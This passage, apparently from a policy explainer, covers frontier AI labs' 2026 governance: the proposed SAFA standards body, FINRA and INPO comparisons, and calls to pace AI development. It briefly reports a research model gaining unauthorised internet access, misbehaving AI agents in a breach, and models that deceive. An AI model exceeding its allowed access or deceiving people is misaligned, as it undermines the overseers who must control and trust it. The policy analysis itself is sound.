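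The proposals could also be combined, with Congress giving legal force to an American body's tests and other countries adopting them through an international forum. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended a similar approach, urging the G7 governments to accept the executives' offer on standards but to bring government and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable.

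### Who endorsed Hassabis's plan

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all publicly praised the plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted is rare among such bitter competitors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The Information reported that Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, and the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya also praised it. Most of them used words such as "thoughtful" or "well reasoned", and Martin Peers, who wrote the article, doubted that the praise would achieve much.

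He had a point, because none of these compliments committed a company to hand over a model. Clark, whose response was the most informative, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and that the results should inform standards and policy. That covers the first half of Hassabis's plan but not compulsory review or a slowdown. OpenAI later went further by promising to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning SAFA.

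### Sincere concern or commercial interest

Axios pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The other obvious explanation for the leaders' calls for rules is that they are sincerely worried about the technology.

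A leader who is worried about safety can be expected to call for restraint whether their company is ahead or behind, and to take precautions that do not depend on anyone else. One who mainly wants an advantage would call for restraint when it would hold back a competitor, and would delay expensive precautions until every rival has agreed to take them.

The timing of Hassabis's statements gives some support to each explanation. A slowdown would have helped Google when he published his July essay. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). But Hassabis opposed a pause in the spring of 2023, when it would also have helped Google because OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Google had released. He has also been asking for international oversight since that year, through several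 changes in Google's competitive position. This makes it hard to dismiss the essay as a reaction to one delayed product.

The plan's contents are less useful for distinguishing safety motives from commercial ones. A predictable review of up to 30 days is better for business than an overnight export order, but someone who cared only about safety would also want a proper procedure. The exemption for smaller models answers part of the complaint about regulatory capture. It does not help open-source developers whose models are good enough to count as frontier, and those developers compete directly with Google.

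Hassabis's conduct is better evidence of his motives. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins, although he told the Stanford audience that keeping them private could have been hugely valuable. He also said that Google's executives readily agreed to the release. This is good evidence that he cares about more than profit, though AlphaFold was never the product Google used to compete with OpenAI.

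When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the company would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later, the pledge was no longer in place and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Hassabis may have been sincere about the pledge, but he could not hold Alphabet to it.

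Google DeepMind has also done less voluntarily than Hassabis's speeches would suggest. It stayed out of the 2025 cross-lab evaluation, and Google did not sign the Paris Call, a safety pledge that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in November 2026. Those two companies also have mixed records. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, as a worried company would, but it had already dropped its promise to pause alone. OpenAI paused some training in August but has not fully kept Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators.

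Concern and self-interest can exist in the same person. In the memo announcing his change of role on 5 August, Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps towards AGI right. He also wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here", as 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) reported.

Google could try the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan on its own. It could give independent testers every new Gemini model a full 30 days before release, let them use tests Google had never seen, and publish what they found. That would delay each release by up to a month and show rivals that Google was serious. Hassabis can recommend this as chair, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab.

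## The plan for a joint standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body in the late summer of 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the talks began before Amodei's essay of the previous day, in which he called on labs to coordinate on testing and auditing.

OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for a body like FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not responded to requests for comment when Claims Journal covered the announcement.

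On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would set up the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. Most later accounts repeat its reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

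The working group had started to consider who might run SAFA. The Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026) listed several people under discussion for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. According to JRJ's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Said to Be Forming an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026), the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

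Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but either could face a conflict of interest, because SAFA might have to decide whether METR qualifies as an auditor or whether OpenAI has followed the rules.

The standards body was not known to have launched by early December 2026, and the companies do not appear to have announced a chief executive or published any rules.

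### Why the federal version stalled

The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered one run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order to create it. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li attributed the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

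Both explanations may be true, since officials could have lost interest because two powerful executives objected. If officials simply disliked the idea, the White House could change its mind and revive it, but if Meta and Nvidia were able to stop it, they could probably do so again.

Trump and Huang both dismissed fears of existential danger from AI on 14 September. Trump called them "a hoax", and Huang told a conference in Los Angeles that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". The Straits Times reported that Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage.

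After the draft order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, according to Li. SAFA's independence from government was therefore partly the government's choice. The administration kept to that approach in the White House Accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as continuing a self-regulatory framework. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, so their leaders were evidently more willing to promise audits than to accept a new regulator.

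### What SAFA would do

The reports describe four main jobs:

- *Testing before release:* SAFA would support tests by third parties before a lab deploys a model.
- *Incident reporting:* it would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- *Specific practices:* it would set out what labs must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made.
- *Auditor qualifications:* it would decide who is competent and independent enough to audit models and labs.

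Making promises specific could change a lot. Two labs could both keep a promise to test their models for dangerous biological abilities, even if one spends two days asking a finished model multiple-choice questions and the other gives specialists a month with a version that has no safeguards. A SAFA standard could specify which tests to run, how long they should last and what counts as a failure.

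If each lab decides what counts as an incident, the one that reports every near miss looks the most dangerous. A common reporting rule would remove this penalty for honesty. Lehane's comparison with airlines is useful because American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and in return the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations. But the airlines did not build that system alone, and only a government could have offered the waiver.

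The need for auditor qualifications is more urgent. The Accord asks companies to hire outside auditors, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could both comply even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a narrow one. An auditor might also be judging safeguards it helped to design. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does lack these definitions.

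Few people have all the skills an audit requires. A specialist in model behaviour may never have audited a company's internal controls, and an accountant who has done that for decades may not know how to make a model misbehave. Desai argues that audits need both kinds of expert and that neither is qualified to assess everything.

SAFA may launch too late to influence the labs' first choice of auditors. The Accord's six signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Even if SAFA launches on schedule, the labs will have contracts with auditors they chose themselves by the time it has written its qualifications for auditors. If SAFA's founders have already hired a firm, they will have some reason to favour qualifications that the firm can meet.

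### What the companies had not settled

The September reports did not explain how SAFA would enforce its rules, and they left its membership unsettled. Li reported that SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first group. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. But without a law or a contract, SAFA couldn't make Meta submit even a highly capable model.

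The working group was also debating whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already tests for dangerous abilities, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up with frontier models. They wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but the group had not decided how the two would divide the work.

The choice affects independence as well as cost. SAFA could probably pay higher salaries and buy more computing power than CAISI, but the money would come from the companies whose models it was testing. If SAFA's tests became much better than CAISI's, the government might come to depend on the industry to tell it which models are dangerous.

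### How FINRA works

The three labs based their plan on FINRA, a private organisation with powers that SAFA would not have. In 1938, Congress allowed American brokers to regulate themselves under federal supervision. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when two older self-regulators merged. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 people who work for them.

Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop doing most of its business. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, but its board must have more public members than industry members, with some industry seats reserved for small firms.

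FINRA writes detailed rules and examines firms to see whether they follow them. It visits the riskiest firms about once a year and the others at least once every four years or so. Its examiners can demand records and question employees, and someone who refuses to cooperate can lose the right to work in the industry.

If FINRA's staff find a violation, they can settle with the firm or bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can impose fines, suspensions or expulsion. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The violations included misleading customers and approving people for risky trades without proper checks.

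The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can overturn penalties or remove FINRA's officers. This supervision also helps make FINRA's power lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government control.

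Even with all these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that earlier offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Many offenders kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry. However, FINRA does publish advisers' disciplinary records, which made the study possible and allow customers to check an adviser before investing with them.

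SAFA, as the September reports describe it, would have no compulsory membership and no equivalent of the SEC. Its founders could partly make up for this with a contract in which each lab agreed to admit examiners, pay fixed penalties and leave a large deposit that it would forfeit if it broke the rules. But a lab could still decline to sign, or leave when its contract ended.

The penalties would also have to be very large. In the worked example of a prisoner's dilemma, a lab was deterred from cheating a careful rival only if the expected fine exceeded 15% of the value of winning the race. Robinhood's fine was about 3% of its revenue for the year, and it went on trading. Fines matter less in an assurance game, where SAFA could do much good just by checking what each member does and truthfully telling the others.

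### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO resembles SAFA more closely because no law created it and it cannot fine anyone. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry.

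About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work, inspects equipment and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shows them to the chief executives of all the companies at an annual meeting, where those whose plants were rated poorly have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so companies pay more for plants with poor ratings.

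The industry's performance improved a great deal after 1979. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over a similar period, reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum possible output to about 90%.

Factors other than INPO also contributed to the improvement. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners to a 10% improvement in operating performance. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out.

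The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the regulator. For several years INPO criticised how the plant was run, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC found that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top two executives soon left.

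Both kinds of oversight can also fail together. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerage firms | Voluntary in law, but every US operator belongs | Undecided |
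| Inspections | Every one to four years, depending on risk | About every two years | Would support outside testers, but might not test models itself |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Poor ratings, higher premiums, pressure from peers | Not specified |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | The NRC regulates the same plants separately | No oversight |
| What the public can see | Penalties and disciplinary records | Very little | Not specified |

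Like the nuclear companies, the labs fear that one company's accident would turn the public against all of them. But the labs compete much harder. When INPO began, most power companies had a local monopoly, so they could show each other how they ran their plants without losing customers, and regulators often let them recover safety costs through higher bills. An AI lab that lets in a competitor's inspectors may reveal the method behind next year's product, so SAFA would probably have to hire its own.

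Nuclear inspectors also had a more stable object to inspect. A reactor stays in one place for decades, so a team can return two years later to see whether its advice worked, but a frontier lab may have replaced its best model several times by then.

### Whether self-policing is too weak

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. At the HumanX conference in Amsterdam, Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, also criticised self-policing by AI labs, as Stan's September article noted.

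The chemical industry's experience supports them. Its main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members had to adopt a code of good practice, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they followed it and the association expelled nobody for ignoring it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. The programme may even have attracted companies that needed a better reputation more than they wanted to change.

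*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, proposes an alternative. A federal regulator would write the standards, using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers, and could never lower them below a level already set. By contrast, SAFA's members might be able to weaken its rules whenever competition became uncomfortable, unless its founding documents prevented it. ARI's regulator could also act in emergencies that its standards did not cover, subject to quick court review. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

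Supporters of SAFA can reply that Congress had not offered them such a regulator. Claims Journal judged in September that the chances of any AI proposal passing that year were slim. A voluntary body could start sooner, find out which tests work and give lawmakers something to copy. Lehane said OpenAI would also support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through."

This is a good argument for starting SAFA, but it does little to justify leaving it as it is. The chemical companies' code had no sanctions, whereas INPO was backed by an insurer and a regulator. SAFA would be more like INPO if insurers charged uncertified labs more, if large customers refused to buy from them, or if Congress made SAFA's standards compulsory. The companies could keep the plan under any of these changes, and the first two would not need a new law.

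### Whether the leaders would write rules for themselves

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a 13 September post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

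Gomez was describing regulatory capture, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The simplest cause is cost. Suppose an annual audit costs $10 million. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%. Investors might then avoid the smaller company, and the larger one would gain customers from a rule it sincerely supported. Desai also warned that if small firms can't afford to take part, gaps in oversight will remain.

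The content of the rules can have a similar effect. The leading labs run their models on their own computers, so they naturally think of safety as monitoring users, closing accounts and withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download can't do any of these things. If SAFA required these measures, no open model above its threshold could pass.

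Such a rule might still be right for the most dangerous abilities. SAFA could limit the risk of capture by setting the result a developer has to achieve and letting the developer choose the method. For example, it could require evidence that a model does not give useful help with dangerous viruses even after a skilled attacker has tried to remove its safeguards. An open developer might meet that standard by leaving the relevant material out of the training data.

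The plan's defenders can also point out that most open developers would be exempt at first. But some people in the industry worry that these developers would have no part in writing the standards, according to Li. They could become subject to the rules a few years later, once their models had improved and the rules had become hard to change. Giving them seats from the beginning would help. FINRA gives seats to small brokers, and Hassabis proposed doing the same for open-source developers.

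The objectors have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the three labs, Meta does not want its models held back, and Nvidia sells more chips when labs build faster. Their complaints deserve the same scrutiny as the labs' promises, and SAFA could test both by publishing draft rules for comment before adopting them.

### A new body in place of action

According to Li, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, whose guidance is optional.

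The companies could answer that this is why they need something stronger. The Forum wasn't designed to certify auditors or judge its members, and a separate organisation might find it easier to criticise them than a trade body. That answer depends on SAFA being able to criticise a member directly and publish the criticism. The labs could also begin some of the work without SAFA, such as agreeing on a common form for incident reports and using it while they are still looking for a chief executive.

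SAFA would also join many existing efforts on AI safety. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, described "a cacophony rather than solutions". It cited a G7 project led by Japan, the European Union's AI Act, a United Nations scientific panel, CAISI's evaluations and a classified American testing process that began in June.

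OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, and calls for a stronger CAISI. Appia could write general criteria, while CAISI handles national security tests and SAFA sets rules for the most capable models. Without an agreed division of work, a lab could choose the body whose tests its model is most likely to pass.

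## Agreeing to slow down

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI before it did. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger: a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, though some forecasts now come close to meeting its condition. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to Ifeng's Chinese-language *DeepMind Co-founder Warns That AI Capability Must Not Outrun Safety* (2026). But his forecast covers the whole field, while the charter's promise applies only if one particular project is close to AGI. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether that project was careful enough and shared its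 values. The promise does not apply if OpenAI thinks it is ahead. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

### Four kinds of restraint

Pacing, or deliberately slowing AI progress, can take four forms. A lab can slow down alone, promise to slow down if others do, agree on a limit with its rivals, or obey a limit set by law.

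A lab can begin a unilateral pause the day it decides to, since it needs nobody's consent, but it alone bears the disadvantages. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in the summer of 2026 that the danger had grown large enough to justify such a pause. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as denying that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. In terms of the worked example of two racing labs, Irving thinks the losses are so large that care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

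In a conditional promise, a lab agrees to slow down if its rivals do too. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires nothing of the lab until its rivals act, but it achieves nothing if every lab waits for another to go first. Hassabis came close to making one at Davos, when he said he thought he would support a pause if all the other big companies joined.

Under an agreed limit, the labs accept the same restriction at the same time, so none has to go first. Ideally, an outsider checks that they keep to it. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver.

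A legal limit also binds companies that would never sign an agreement, but the United States has no such limit. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, noted that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI systems improve themselves indefinitely and then releasing the result.

Most supporters of pacing want something milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that he and most supporters he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

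That only makes sense if progress would otherwise speed up enormously. Hammond expects this once AI systems can carry out every stage of AI research. He thinks improvements as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which currently take three to six months, would then arrive at least once every 24 hours.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement addressed to the US government. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

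In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) noted that the workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to experts she cites, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Employees of Anthropic account for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

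Relative to its size, Anthropic had by far the most signers. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quoted, divided the signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The 1.9% figure is probably too high for DeepMind because some of the Google signers worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

The most senior signers from Google DeepMind were Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Several of its well-known safety researchers also signed, including Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Victoria Krakovna and Mary Phuong. Nanda said that coordinating a change of pace would be hard and need preparation, so having the option was obviously good.

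Amodei signed the statement himself. Mowshowitz and Nolan did not list Hassabis or Altman among the prominent signers, although Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Altman had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz mentioned no endorsement from Google, and Google's employees could not commit Alphabet by signing.

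Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement was too soft. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain machines that were rapidly making themselves more intelligent.

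Mowshowitz replied that the wording was vague on purpose, so that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. Among those who did, Ball wanted a plan in case a slowdown became necessary, while his OpenAI colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the labs are worried, but not that they support any particular limit.

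### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to start slowing down, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cited the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

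Some outsiders reject the first reason. When Anthropic raised the subject in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI simply to keep progressing. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called it a "hype train". If they are right, the case for pacing depends much more on accidents such as the breach, which better security and monitoring might prevent without a general slowdown.

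Amodei did not support the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because he thought the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent those problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that if the labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

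His plan has three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators:* every frontier lab would admit them, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
- *Democratic coordination:* frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
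- *Global coordination:* democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Labs would keep training models under this plan. Each would take enough time to align and safeguard its models, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so.

Amodei supports talks with China on AI safety but also wants to keep it behind in AI development. He has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also wants the United States to maintain its export controls on advanced chips, because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Anthropic takes the same view in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

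In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than shows, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. It is unclear how large a lead would have to be to matter, or how a slightly better model would give a country military dominance. Bauschard also asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. This is a serious problem for the third step of the plan, because China has little reason to accept limits whose stated purpose includes keeping it in second place.

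### How the other leaders replied

Altman replied within hours, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

Hassabis thought the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Ifeng reported that Legg told the Financial Times that slowing releases without completely halting development was worth considering, but that the parties still had to discuss seriously how to do it. Their reported remarks did not commit Google to any of the three steps.

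David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had already criticised Amodei's approach to regulation in August. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for slow service. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's complaint is about bureaucracy, and it would be a stronger objection to a licensing office that was slow by accident than to a limit meant to cause delay.

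Trump rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed. They gained a legal reason to be careful as well on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

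### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel that turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The timing suited him. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have called for a bill, although the White House may resist it.

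Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for such a law:

- requirements for labs to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly help outsiders see what a lab is doing, while the speed limits would restrict its activities. To be effective, the limits would have to apply inside the lab, where AI systems help design their successors, as well as to the products it sells.

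Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it has obeyed every AI law.

Anthropic says it has taken several first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. The steps include its work with embedded evaluators, which began in the autumn. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

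Amodei also described how one lab can influence its rivals without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

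That admission troubles Mowshowitz (2026), who replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports the principles on state law and liability, but considers Anthropic's idea of "the top" woefully inadequate. He therefore thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence in return for safety practices that are not good enough. Hiring can probably spread practices that are easy to adopt and that researchers like. It is much less likely to spread a slowdown, because a lab that slows down has less to offer ambitious researchers.

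### What the labs did afterwards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates of the company's second halt to training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded Google's releases.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Announces a pause of about two weeks in some reinforcement learning |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Rates Astra's hacking ability "Critical" |
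| By 17 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 October | Google | Opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| November | Anthropic | Introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | Google | Releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |

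OpenAI's halts were real sacrifices for a company short of computing power, and it did not wait for its rivals to join in. But both followed its own failures. OpenAI called the September halt after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed 11 days later. The halts are evidence that OpenAI will act responsibly by stopping when it finds a specific fault, but they provide little evidence about whether it would slow down to let safety research catch up.

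In a letter reproduced by Mowshowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that their companies had each promised to stop or delay work in certain circumstances. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if a model's abilities became critical, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. It later rated Astra "Critical" and released it no more than 16 days after that. OpenAI had locked the model down and taken extra precautions in the meantime, so it may have kept its word, but under a promise of this kind the company decides when its own safeguards are strong enough.

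Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind criticised how quickly OpenAI had released Astra. In an essay for the new DeepMind Institute, which studies the effects of AGI on society, they described a worrying decline in how much of the model's reasoning people could follow. They thought competition might make companies less motivated to fix this and that regulation could help. However, Ifeng reported that they also argued the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to be transparent. Google then released a new model about every 12 days. Their argument was about transparency, so this pace was compatible with it, but it hardly looked like the "correct" direction that Hassabis had endorsed.

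### Measuring the pace

Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a lab is advancing, because a release can be a small or cheap variant of an earlier model. Judged by release dates alone, all three labs seem to have ignored the call to slow down, Google most of all. But Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall when it came out, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it did not advance the frontier. A lab that releases four models, each slightly better than the last, may also be advancing more slowly than one that releases a single, much better model.

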